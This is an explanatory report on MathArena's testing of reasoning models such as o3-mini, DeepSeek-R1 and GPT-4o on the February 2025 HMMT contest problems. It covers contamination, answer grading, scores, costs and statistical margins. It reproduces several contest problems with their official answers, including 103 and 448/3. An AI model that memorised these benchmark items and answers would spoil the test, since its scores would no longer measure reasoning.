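# MathArena's evaluation of reasoning models on the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament

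## What did MathArena test, and how did it grade the answers?

MathArena tests language models on mathematics contests within days of each contest. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers a prompt by generating text. In February 2025, the project's researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute of Sofia University, gave a range of models 30 new problems from HMMT February, a high-school contest run by Harvard and MIT students. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini at its "high" setting got 67.5% right, DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek got 41.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 5.8%.

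Both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which means their developers trained them to write out a long chain of working before giving an answer. On a hard problem, the working can run to thousands of words and include false starts and corrections. GPT-4o did not have this training and writes far less working before it answers. Users of o3-mini can also set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, which controls how much working it does.

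The MathArena website was new that winter. *o3-mini tops the AIME 2025 math leaderboard*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, introduced it to readers when its latest contest was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Mislav Balunovic, Jasper Dekoninck, Ivo Petrov, Nikola Jovanovic and Martin Vechev released the MathArena paper in May and later presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. By then they had run more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

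### Why the problems had to be new

The hurry is meant to avoid contamination, which is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in the data that developers use to train or tune a model. Developers train language models on text from the web, which is full of old contest problems with worked solutions. For example, problems and answers from AIME, a 15-question contest held in two versions a year, circulate widely online. When a model released in 2025 solves a problem from AIME 2024, it may have worked the problem out or reproduced an answer from its training data, and the final answer looks the same either way.

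Balunovic and colleagues also worry that a developer who never trains on the old problems can still use them to choose between versions of a model. The chosen version scored best partly by luck, so its score on those problems overstates its ability.

One way around this is to keep the problems secret, as with FrontierMath, a private collection of very hard problems. The MathArena researchers object that outsiders then cannot check the results, and that the owner can give only some companies access. Writing new problems is another option, but it is expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in dozens of subjects, needed a prize pool of 500,000 dollars to attract questions. Altering old problems, say by changing the numbers or a condition, is cheaper, but the same reasoning often solves both versions, and that reasoning may appear many times in a model's training data.

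A contest held last weekend has none of these drawbacks. Its organisers write the problems anyway, check them for originality, and publish everything afterwards. Querying the models for all the paper's experiments cost about 2,000 dollars.

The protection does expire, though. Once HMMT has posted its solutions, any later model may have trained on them, so MathArena's leaderboard puts a warning sign beside models that came out after the contest. For models already on sale when the students sat down, the date of the contest settles the matter, at least as far as these exact problems are concerned. (A new problem can still resemble an old one.)

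### The contest

HMMT, whose initials once stood for Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, began in 1998. It holds two contests a year, an easier one in November and a harder one in February. It held the February contest for the 28th time on 15 February 2025, at MIT (HMMT, 2025). Each model's release date should be compared with that date.

The students sat five rounds that day. Three were individual rounds, covering algebra and number theory, then geometry, then combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Students had 50 minutes for each individual round and could not use a calculator. Each had ten final-answer problems, for which graders mark only the final number or expression.

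MathArena's 30 problems are almost certainly the 30 from these rounds, although Balunovic and colleagues do not name the rounds. The count matches, and their appendix lists "Problem 15" of the HMMT set as similar to an online puzzle about the longest path on a small grid. The fifth problem in HMMT's *Combinatorics Round* (2025) concerns the longest closed walk through the doors of an 11 × 11 grid of cells, and it would be number 15 if the combinatorics problems followed the ten from algebra.

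That leaves out the Team Round and the Guts Round. HMMT's *Team Round* (2025) consists of ten problems that require proofs, which a program that compares final answers can't grade. In one, teams had to determine whether a square can be cut into finitely many triangles with angles of 30°, 75° and 75°. The answer is no, which a team could guess, but the marks are for the argument. MathArena does test models on proofs from other contests, with two human judges for each solution. The Guts Round is a race in which teams collect short-answer problems four at a time. Most of those would have suited automatic grading, except for the estimation problems at the end, where a close answer can earn partial credit.

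The first problem in HMMT's *Algebra and Number Theory Round* (2025) shows what the easy end of the test looks like. The task is to add up all the positive divisors of 9! that end in the digit 1. Here 9! is 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880, and its prime factorisation is

9! = 2⁷ · 3⁴ · 5 · 7.

This number has 160 divisors, too many to list comfortably by hand. But a divisor that ends in 1 can't be a multiple of 2 or 5, so it must have the form 3ᵃ · 7ᵇ, with a between 0 and 4 and b either 0 or 1. That leaves ten candidates: 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 7, 21, 63, 189 and 567. Only 1, 21 and 81 end in 1, so the answer is their sum, 103.

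The last combinatorics problem is much harder. Fifteen snakes, each one unit long, are evenly spaced around a circle with a circumference of 45 units. Every second, each snake moves one unit left or right at random, and snakes that touch merge and then move as one. The task is to find the expected time until only one snake is left. HMMT's solution takes the two neighbouring snakes that will become the ends of the final snake and treats the distance between them as a random walk. For n snakes, the expected time is 2(n² − 1)/3 seconds, which is 448/3 for fifteen snakes.

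HMMT answers can be numbers like 448/3, whereas every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Only six of the 20 answers in HMMT's algebra and combinatorics rounds would be allowed at AIME. The others include 1 − 2/π and 2²⁵ · 26!, and one problem has a pair of numbers as its answer, (−1 + √17)/2 and (−1 − √17)/2. This makes a lucky guess much less likely than on AIME, but it also makes grading harder to automate.

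### From problem sheet to score

The researchers first copied the problems from their source into a standard template and checked each one by hand for typing and formatting errors, which can change the mathematics. For example, the third algebra problem contains the expression 2⁸ · 3⁴. Text copied from a PDF often loses its superscripts, which would turn this expression into 28 · 34 and change the answer.

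Each model then received the problem and one line of instructions, which told it to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using the command `\boxed{}` from LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use to write formulas. For AIME, the researchers added that the answer is an integer between 0 and 999, but for HMMT they gave no hint about its form. The models, like the students, had no calculator, and they could not run code to search for an answer. MathArena allows code only on Project Euler, a collection of problems that typically need a computer program.

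Models also have settings, such as how much randomness goes into choosing each word. The researchers used the settings recommended by each model's provider. Trying several settings and keeping the best would have fitted the models to the test, a smaller version of the problem the researchers set out to avoid.

The May 2025 version of the paper gives a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt. A token is a unit of model output, about a short word or part of one, so the limit allows roughly a short book's worth of working. An attempt that reaches the limit before the model writes its boxed answer leaves no answer to grade.

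A language model can produce the right answer to a problem once and a wrong one the next time, because chance plays a part in the text it generates. MathArena therefore put every problem to every model four times. Accuracy is the share of correct answers among all the attempts:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ (30 problems × 4 attempts).

Researchers also call this pass@1, since it estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Other scoring rules can give more credit. Suppose a model answers the 9! problem with 103, 103, 82 and 22. MathArena's rule gives it half the credit. It would get full credit under a majority vote, which takes the most common answer as the model's answer, or under a rule that counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Because MathArena used neither rule, its percentages can be converted directly into counts of correct answers. Out of 120 answers, o3-mini at high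 effort got 81 right, DeepSeek-R1 got 50 and GPT-4o got 7.

The next step is to check whether each boxed answer matches the official one. This is trivial for an answer like 103. But HMMT prints the answer to the seventh algebra problem in two forms, 9√23/23 and 9/√23. Both equal about 1.877, but a program that compares them character by character would mark one of them wrong. The MathArena researchers therefore wrote a parser, a program that turns the LaTeX in the box, including fractions, roots and lists, into a symbolic expression that a computer can manipulate. The parser uses SymPy, a software library for algebra, to test whether the expression is equivalent to the official answer. This makes the grading slightly more lenient than the contest's, because HMMT requires simplified answers. An equivalence test would accept 2/1152 for 1/576, for example, although a student who wrote that would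 be breaking the contest's rules.

With only 120 answers per model, the parser has to be nearly perfect. One misread answer moves a score by 0.83 percentage points, and parser errors tend to come in groups. If a model writes its correct answer to a problem in a form the parser cannot read on all four attempts, its score falls by 3.3 points. For GPT-4o, which had seven correct answers, that would be more than half its score. Parser errors are less likely to explain the gap between o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. That gap is 31 answers, so the parser would have had to misread all four of DeepSeek-R1's attempts at eight problems to account for it.

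Balunovic and colleagues built an interface that highlights suspicious cases for a person to check. These include answers that the parser could not process and responses where the correct answer appears in the working but the parser failed to extract it. The interface also highlights very short responses, since the company serving the model may have cut them off. If that happened often, the researchers would consider running the model again through another company.

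As a second precaution, a language model also judges whether each final answer means the same as the official one. If the judge and the parser disagree, a person reads the response and corrects the parser where necessary. The first precaution mostly catches right answers that the parser marked wrong. It would miss a wrong answer that the parser accepted, but the judge could catch it. If the judge and the parser made the same mistake, probably nobody would check the response.

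It is less clear how much of this grading process was in place in February. The researchers name Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, but Google first released that model in April 2025, two months after the contest. The researchers do not say whether a different model judged the answers when the HMMT scores were first published, or whether no model did. This doubt is minor because anyone who distrusts the parser can grade the answers again. MathArena keeps the problems and raw model answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

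None of these checks covers the reasoning. For example, one of HMMT's solutions to the tenth algebra problem, whose answer is a pair of numbers, reaches an equation with three roots, 3/2 and the two correct values. The problem states that there are two possible values, so a solver can guess that 3/2 is the root to discard. The official solution makes this guess and then proves it in several more lines. A model that stopped at the guess would get full credit, and so would a student, since HMMT also grades its individual rounds only on the final answers.

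## How well did o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and the other models do?

Of the models MathArena tested that were public before the contest, o3-mini at high effort did best, with 81 correct answers out of 120. At medium effort it got 64, and o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, got 58. The table compares each model's HMMT score, from Balunovic and colleagues, with its score on AIME 2025, which also has 30 problems across its two versions.

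| Model | Developer | First released | HMMT February 2025 | Correct out of 120 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | 31 January 2025 | 67.5% | 81 | 86.7% |
| o3-mini (medium) | OpenAI | 31 January 2025 | 53.3% | 64 | 76.7% |
| o1 (medium) | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | 48.3% | 58 | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 41.7% | 50 | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 35.8% | 43 | 53.3% |
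| o3-mini (low) | OpenAI | 31 January 2025 | 28.3% | 34 | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 26 December 2024 | 13.3% | 16 | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Google | 5 February 2025 | 7.5% | 9 | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 5.8% | 7 | 11.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 1.7% | 2 | 3.3% |

Some well-known models came out just too late to be included. xAI announced Grok 3 two days after the contest, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, a week after that. The table gives first release dates, but developers updated some of these models later under the same name, so a later version could have seen the answers. This hardly matters for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since a model that had memorised the answers would have got more than seven right.

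DeepSeek-R1 did much better than the models without long reasoning. It got 50 out of 120 answers right, more than the 34 that DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got combined. o3-mini at high effort got 81.

The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is the most useful of these, because DeepSeek built both models on the same base. To make R1, it gave the base model further training, much of it reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In this kind of training, the model tries a problem many times, and the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers become more likely. R1 got three times as many HMMT answers right as V3. R1 is much more closely related to V3 than to GPT-4o, though the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because V3 also had its own further training.

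Along with R1, DeepSeek released several smaller models made by distillation, which here means training an existing small model on solutions R1 had written. R1 and these smaller models are all open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The 32-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions each got 40 answers right (33.3%), and the 14-billion version got 38 (31.7%). R1 has 671 billion parameters, though it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The 14-billion version therefore got three-quarters as many answers right as R1 with about a fiftieth of the parameters, and it easily beat DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

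Going from 14 billion to 70 billion parameters added only two correct answers. This may be because DeepSeek built the 14B and 32B versions from Alibaba's Qwen models and the 70B version from Meta's Llama. There was also a limit to how far the method could shrink a model without hurting its results. The version with 1.5 billion parameters got only 14 answers right.

### More working, more correct answers

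The three settings of o3-mini come close to a controlled experiment because only the reasoning effort changes. At low effort, o3-mini wrote about 2,500 tokens per answer and got 34 HMMT answers right. At medium effort it wrote about 6,900 tokens and got 64 right, and at high effort it wrote about 14,500 tokens and got 81 right. The token counts are averages over AIME and HMMT, the final-answer contests o3-mini took, so they are probably a little low for HMMT alone.

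Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort brought diminishing returns. Going from low to medium effort added about 4,400 tokens per answer and 30 correct answers, while going from medium to high added about 7,600 tokens per answer and 17 correct answers. An o3-mini score still means little without the effort setting, because the model came first in the table at high effort but behind the 14-billion-parameter copy of R1 at low effort.

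Length alone doesn't produce correct answers, however. DeepSeek-V3 wrote about as much as o3-mini did at low effort, around 2,500 tokens, but got fewer than half as many answers right. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote more than any other model in the table, about 20,000 tokens per answer, and still got only 14 right. Training had made it write at length, but much of what it wrote didn't help solve the problems. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did very little long reasoning, averaging 814 and 542 tokens.

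### Why scores fell between AIME and HMMT

Every model in the table did worse on HMMT than on AIME. At high effort, o3-mini fell from 104 correct answers on AIME to 81 on HMMT, a drop of 23. R1 dropped by 34 and o1 by 40.

The simplest explanation is that HMMT's problems are harder. HMMT's *Testing Information* says the February problems range from the middle of AIME to a level suitable for national olympiads such as the USAMO, the United States proof contest. Art of Problem Solving, an education company, rates the first five problems in each individual round 5 on its wiki's ten-point difficulty scale and the last five 6, which would put half of the 30 problems at level 6. Such problems are rarer at AIME. *Math competitions*, an analysis of MathArena results by the research group Epoch AI, includes only four AIME problems at that level.

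These ratings are crude because they depend on a problem's position in the round and not on its content. The divisor problem about 9! is rated 5, as are the four problems after it, although it is surely easier than most of them. If the ratings are roughly right, o3-mini got at least 21 of its 81 correct answers in the harder half of the test, since each half accounts for 60 answers. R1's 50 correct answers could all have come from the easier half.

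The form of the answer may also play a small part. AIME answers are always integers, so a model can rule out any fraction it arrives at, but on HMMT a fraction may be correct.

The harder contest also separated models that had looked similar. Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), a newsletter post from the week after the first AIME paper, described o1 and o3-mini at high effort as roughly comparable. Over both AIME papers, o1 got 98 of 120 answers right and o3-mini got 104. On HMMT the gap grew from six answers to 23. o3-mini's AIME score was already so high that it had little room to extend its lead there.

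At medium effort, o3-mini gave six fewer correct answers than o1 on AIME and six more on HMMT. Gaps this small could be due to chance, so neither result shows which model was better at mathematics.

### What each attempt cost

One attempt at every problem in a contest cost about $1.92 with o3-mini at high effort, $24.06 with o1 and $0.84 with R1. These figures, like the token counts, are averages over several contests. MathArena ran each contest four times, so it paid four times as much.

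o1 cost more than twelve times as much as o3-mini at high effort and got fewer answers right. The difference in cost came from OpenAI's prices, since o1 averaged about 13,300 tokens per answer, slightly fewer than o3-mini. For a 30-problem contest, the costs work out at about $60 per million tokens for o1 and $4.40 for o3-mini. OpenAI released the two models less than two months apart, so the price of a good answer to this kind of problem fell very quickly.

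GPT-4o cost $0.26 per contest, but it got so few answers right that each correct one cost about 10 cents over AIME and HMMT together, compared with 8 cents for o3-mini at high effort and $1.23 for o1. R1 was the cheapest of the four at about 5 cents per correct answer, although its average also includes at least one easier contest. Despite its lower score, R1 would have been a reasonable choice for someone who could check the answers, but anyone who needed each answer to be right the first time would have had good reason to pay for o3-mini.

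### Results by branch of mathematics

Balunovic and colleagues also sorted the problems into algebra, number theory, geometry and combinatorics, but they published results by topic only for several contests pooled together, not for HMMT alone. The models in the next table took only AIME and HMMT among those contests, so their figures are the closest available to an HMMT breakdown.

| Branch (AIME and HMMT together) | o3-mini (high) | o1 (medium) | o3-mini (low) | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
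|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 84.4% | 67.2% | 39.1% | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Number theory | 80.0% | 75.0% | 52.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Geometry | 71.1% | 59.2% | 46.1% | 28.9% | 10.5% |
| Combinatorics | 72.4% | 61.8% | 23.7% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

Across all the models MathArena tested, including later ones, accuracy averaged 68.6% in number theory, 64.5% in algebra, 55.5% in geometry and 48.8% in combinatorics. R1's scores follow the same order, at 78.3%, 68.5%, 63.9% and 52.6%, but they also include BRUMO, a Brown University contest on which R1 did much better than on HMMT.

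Combinatorics was the hardest branch for most models, and GPT-4o got all 76 of its combinatorics attempts wrong. The strongest models did worse in geometry than in algebra, but o3-mini at low effort, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o did better in geometry.

Balunovic and colleagues offer an explanation for both halves of this pattern. Models mostly solve geometry problems by placing the figure on a coordinate grid, writing equations for its lines and circles, and working through the algebra. This is laborious but needs little insight, so even a weak model can solve the easier problems that way. Harder problems tend to need a well-chosen extra line or a hidden similarity between triangles, and the researchers think current models lack the spatial intuition to find these. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading solutions, not from an experiment. The samples are also small. The two contests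 have only ten number theory problems, so one problem that a model always gets right adds ten percentage points to its score in that subject.

HMMT has somewhat more geometry and combinatorics than AIME, but this can't have caused much of the fall in scores. If o3-mini at high effort had been as accurate in each subject on HMMT as on AIME, the different mix would have lowered its score by only one or two points, but it fell by 19.

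### Comparison with the best students

Balunovic and colleagues put the score of the top 1% of students at HMMT at 66.8%. At high effort, o3-mini scored 67.5%, a lead of less than one answer in 120, so the two are effectively level. DeepSeek-R1 was 25 percentage points behind.

The researchers don't say how they worked out the 66.8%. It can't be one student's share of correct answers, because 20 out of 30 is 66.7% and 21 out of 30 is 70%. It may be an average over all the students in the top 1%, in which case o3-mini would have matched a typical member of that group. Or it may be an estimate of the score needed to get into the group, in which case o3-mini would only just have got in. It may also be a share of the available points, which would measure something different from the models' scores.

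Each HMMT problem is worth between 3 and 10 points, and HMMT sets the exact weights after the contest based on which students solved which problems. For example, a student who solves 12 problems worth 6 points each would score 72 and beat a student who solves 15 problems worth 4 points each, who would score 60. MathArena gives every problem the same weight, so we can't tell from o3-mini's 81 correct answers out of 120 where it would have placed in the contest.

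The students also worked under much tighter limits. They had an average of five minutes per problem, and HMMT held the three individual rounds one after another between 10:30 and 13:50, after a morning team round and before lunch. The models had no time limit, only a cap on how much they could write, and they started each problem fresh. But students could leave a problem that was going badly to work on another or check an earlier answer, while a model couldn't shift effort between problems.

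The models' four attempts at each problem gave them little advantage over a student's single attempt, because MathArena averaged the results.

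## Could memorisation or chance explain the scores?

Memorisation is a poor explanation for the HMMT scores, because every model in the table was released before the contest. Chance is harder to dismiss, because the test has only 30 problems. It can't explain the gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o, but it could easily have reversed the order of some models with closer scores.

### What the contest date rules out

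The contest date rules out memorised answers only if a model stayed the same until MathArena tested it. This is easy to guarantee for R1, which is open-weight, because a downloaded copy doesn't change. OpenAI runs o3-mini on its own servers and could in principle have updated it between the contest and the test. Balunovic and colleagues reply that they test models within hours, or at most a few days, of a contest, and that developers need much longer to add new data to a model.

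Memorisation also explains the results poorly. A model can recall an answer without much reasoning, yet o3-mini got more than twice as many answers right at high effort as at low effort.

The competition's date does not rule out older, similar problems in the models' training data. The researchers looked for such problems with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and reports what it finds. They list similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems but only one HMMT problem. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos had reported two of the AIME cases to them.

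Some of the AIME matches are very close. The first AIME problem comes down to finding the number bases b for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7, and the list includes a Quora question about exactly that. The HMMT match is looser. It pairs the grid-walk problem with the path puzzle from the first section, which uses only a 3 × 3 grid, so the puzzle might suggest an approach but doesn't contain the answer.

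Even if o3-mini at high effort solved the grid problem on all four attempts because it had seen the puzzle, leaving that problem out would only lower its score from 67.5% to 66.4%. Leaving out the eight matched AIME problems would lower its AIME score from 86.7% to 81.8% at worst. The real effect is probably smaller, since Balunovic and colleagues found that the matches were mostly easier problems. A web search can miss matches, though, especially in problem collections that aren't on the open web.

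### Signs of memorisation on older contests

The researchers also used the new contests to estimate how much contamination had inflated scores on older ones. They compared each model's 2024 and 2025 scores, using the students' results to correct for any difference in difficulty between the two years' problems.

If a student needed 60% to beat nine-tenths of the field in 2024 but only 50% in 2025, the 2025 problems were harder. A model that scored 50% on them should then score about 60% on the 2024 problems. Repeating this for other positions in the field gives a line that converts any 2025 score into an expected 2024 score. A model that was expected to score 60% on the 2024 problems but scored 75% would be 15 points above the line, and contamination would be a likely reason.

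On AIME, most models were 10% to 20% above the human line. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, was nearly 60% above it. The researchers probably mean percentage points, but they don't say so. QwQ stands out on either reading, though the implied scores are very different. It scored 33.3% on AIME 2025. If the two years were equally hard, a gap of nearly 60 percentage points would put its AIME 2024 score at about 90%, while a relative gap of nearly 60% would put it at about 53%.

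The gap was much smaller on HMMT. Balunovic and colleagues think this is because HMMT is less well known, so its old problems are less likely to be in training data.

The human line corrects only for how hard the problems are for students. If AIME 2024 happened to have more problems that suit language models, every model would score above the line without having memorised anything. This could explain part of the 10% to 20% gap that most models share, but not QwQ's much larger gap, because the other models faced the same problems.

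Independent evidence also suggests that AIME 2024 is an unreliable test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested small open-weight models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning. For one of them, LIMR, which was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the extra training raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%, but accuracy on AIME 2025 went from 8.7% to 7.8% (all averages over ten runs). The lack of improvement on the newer problems suggests that the training had fitted the model to the older test. Models trained on a stronger model's written solutions, such as R1's distilled versions, kept more of their gains.

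The same kind of comparison had seemed reassuring in February 2025. After the first AIME paper, Lemmata wrote that the models' 2025 performance was in line with 2024, which eased some of the worry about contamination. Balunovic and colleagues say their February results showed that reasoning models' scores on older contests carried over well to newer ones.

Both findings can be true. If the high scores on old contests had come only from memory, the models would have failed on new problems, but o3-mini scored 86.7% on AIME 2025. Still, a model that can solve 70% of new problems might score 85% on old ones because it has seen some of them. Lemmata also had only 15 new problems and compared raw scores. If students found the 2024 papers harder, equal raw scores would suggest that the models' 2024 scores were inflated.

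An inflated AIME 2024 score could mislead someone choosing between two similar models. It does not affect the HMMT scores, which come from new problems.

### The margin of error

Chance affects the scores in several ways. A model can guess correctly. Lemmata noticed, for example, that o1 once gave the right answer to an AIME problem after completely wrong reasoning. A model can also make a mistake on one attempt and not on the next. The contest's organisers might also have picked 30 different problems that suited the model better or worse.

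To put a margin on each score, Balunovic and colleagues treat every answer as the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "correct" with probability p. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ N),

where N is the number of tosses. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For o3-mini at high effort, p is 0.675. With N = 120, the standard error is √(0.675 × 0.325 ÷ 120) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points, which gives the published margin of ±8.4 points.

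The researchers describe N as the number of questions, which is 30, but their published margins match the formula only if N is the number of answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, uses the same formula and defines the number as "model solutions". Using N = 30 doubles every margin. The table gives both versions; the doubled margins were calculated for this report and appear in neither paper.

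| Model | HMMT score | Published margin (N = 120) | Margin with N = 30 | Rank interval among 34 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5% | ±8.4 | ±16.8 | 4–8 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 53.3% | ±8.9 | ±17.9 | 8–15 |
| o1 (medium) | 48.3% | ±8.9 | ±17.9 | 9–16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.7% | ±8.8 | ±17.6 | 12–19 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | ±4.2 | ±8.4 | 31–34 |

Four attempts at one problem usually give less evidence about a model's ability than single attempts at four different problems. If a model always solved 20 of the 30 problems and always failed the other ten, three more attempts at each would add nothing, and the 120 answers would amount to 30 results. If it instead had the same 67.5% chance on every problem, all 120 answers would count separately. Real models fall between these extremes because they always solve some problems, never solve others and solve the rest only some of the time.

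Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives names to the two kinds of chance involved. Prediction noise is the variation that appears when a model answers the same problem again. Data noise comes from which problems happened to be on the test. Their variances add up, so for 30 problems with four attempts at each,

(standard error)² = (data variance + prediction variance ÷ 4) ÷ 30.

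For o3-mini at high effort, the variances from prediction noise and data noise add up to 0.675 × 0.325, or about 0.22. The margin of error is ±8.4 points if all of this is prediction noise, ±16.8 if all of it is data noise, and about ±13 if it is split evenly. More attempts at each problem would reduce only the prediction noise.

A margin of ±8.4 is therefore wide enough, and perhaps slightly too wide, for estimating how well o3-mini does on these 30 problems, but it is too narrow for estimating how well it does on problems of this kind.

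### What repeated runs can show

Balunovic and colleagues checked MathArena's method by collecting 100 answers to each problem from each of four models. They divided these into 25 sets of four attempts per problem and calculated an HMMT score for each set in the same way as the published scores. Each model's 25 scores clustered tightly, which they take as support for averaging over four attempts.

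The experiment measures prediction noise. All 25 scores came from the same 30 problems, so the experiment can't show how much a score would change with 30 different problems. It also left out o3-mini and R1, though it included two of R1's distilled versions.

A simulation in *Beyond Benchmarks* has the same limit because it keeps the problems fixed. It assigns each model a probability of solving each problem, draws four new attempts per problem 1,000 times, and counts how often the 95% interval contains the model's true average. The intervals contained it 95.99% of the time, very close to the intended 95%.

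Hochlehnert and colleagues are more worried about prediction noise. They ran nine small models 20 times each on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics tests, and reported that scores from single runs had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small, more than twice as many as MathArena used.

The top of that range seems too high to be a standard deviation. If a model answers 30 problems independently, chance can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and none of the AIME figures in their main results exceeds 8.9. Averaging four runs halves the noise, so a standard deviation of 6 points between single runs becomes 3, which is less than the 4.3-point standard error behind o3-mini's published margin. Both groups also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 on AIME 2025 and got similar scores, 20.0% in MathArena's test and 22.3% in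 theirs.

### Which gaps between models are real

Comparing two models on the same problems is more reliable than judging either one alone, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores and much of the luck cancels out. Wang recommends such paired comparisons for this reason, and Balunovic and colleagues use a paired permutation test.

The test comparing o3-mini at high effort with R1 uses 120 pairs of answers, each containing one answer from each model to the same problem. In total, o3-mini has 31 more correct answers. If the models were equally good, it wouldn't matter which answer in a pair came from which model. A program therefore swaps the two answers in each pair with a probability of one half, then recalculates the difference. Repeating this many times shows how large a gap chance alone tends to produce. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, the researchers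 call it significant.

They repeat this for every pair of models and turn the results into rank intervals. The interval of 4–8 for o3-mini at high effort means that three of the other 33 models did significantly better and 26 did significantly worse. (The formula in the paper's appendix swaps the two counts, which would put the best model last, but the published intervals are the right way round.)

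On this test, o3-mini at high effort was better than o1, R1 and GPT-4o. The intervals for o1 and R1 overlap, so their eight-answer difference doesn't show which was better. The intervals for o1 and o3-mini at medium effort also overlap, so their order is unclear too. The high and medium settings of o3-mini aren't necessarily tied, even though both intervals include rank 8. Only three of the models that scored below o3-mini at high effort were not significantly worse, and three other models were closer to it than its own medium setting was.

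The permutation test also treats four attempts at a problem as four separate pairs, which can make a gap look more certain than it is. Suppose o3-mini always solved nine problems that o1 always failed, o1 always solved three that o3-mini always failed, and they tied on the rest. Then o3-mini would lead by 36 answers to 12, a gap of 24, which is close to the real gap of 23. Chance would produce a lead of 36 to 12 less than once in a thousand times if each answer were independent, but it would produce the equivalent lead of 9 problems to 3 about one time in seven.

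Real models are less consistent than this. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Wang found that when comparing models, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. If the same is true of HMMT, the permutation test's margins are too narrow by at most about a quarter, and o3-mini's lead over o1 probably still holds.

Chance is a less likely explanation for o3-mini's lead over R1 than for its lead over o1. With N = 30 and no benefit from pairing, the gap between two models with these scores would have to exceed about 24 points to be significant. o3-mini's leads over R1 (25.8 points) and GPT-4o (61.7 points) exceed that threshold, but its lead over o1 (19.2 points) does not.

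The ten models in the earlier table finished in almost the same order on a second contest, AIME, as on HMMT. Only two pairs of neighbours changed places: o1 with o3-mini at medium effort, and DeepSeek-V3 with Gemini 2.0 Pro. The broad order therefore doesn't depend on one set of 30 problems, though a similar order is likely when scores are spread as widely as 2% to 68%.

### Settings that can hold a model back

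None of these margins covers mistakes in how the researchers ran a model. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes several that MathArena made or narrowly avoided, most of them with later models:

- Some services that ran GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, ignored the reasoning-effort setting and always used medium. The researchers noticed because they couldn't reproduce OpenAI's own scores.
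- The service for GLM, a Chinese model family, cut off requests that stayed idle for several minutes, so the model often failed to respond on harder problems.
- Claude Opus 4.6 kept reaching its limit of 128,000 tokens until the researchers switched on an outdated setting.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its final answer in a box. The researchers now ask any model that does this to restate its answer.
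- Gemini 3 Flash stopped reasoning too early when the prompt contained the phrase "think step by step". Removing the phrase raised its score significantly.

The HMMT 2025 prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step. It isn't clear whether this affected any of the models in the table.

Hardware can also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter version of R1 on five computer clusters, and its AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 6 points. Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, shifted some models' scores by up to 15 points. MathArena reduces this risk by using each provider's recommended settings, but those aren't always the best for contest problems.

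The mistakes that MathArena found mostly lowered scores, so they can't explain why o3-mini did well. They could have exaggerated its lead if they had affected only its rivals. To account for its whole lead over R1, a fault would have had to cause 31 of R1's 70 wrong answers. If that many responses had been cut short, the researchers' check for suspiciously short responses would probably have caught the problem.

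## How does the result fit into AI's progress in mathematics?

Newer models soon beat o3-mini's top score of 67.5%. MathArena kept testing new models on the same 30 problems, and the October 2025 version of the paper by Balunovic and colleagues includes the results. The last three rows of the table come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), which reports the company's own tests.

| Model | First released | HMMT February 2025 | Out before the contest? |
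|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5.8% | Yes |
| o1 (medium) | December 2024 | 48.3% | Yes |
| o3-mini (high) | January 2025 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 82.5% | No |
| o4-mini (high) | April 2025 | 82.5% | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 92.5% | No |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 88.3% | No |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 96.3% | No |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 99.4% | No |
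| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 100% | No |

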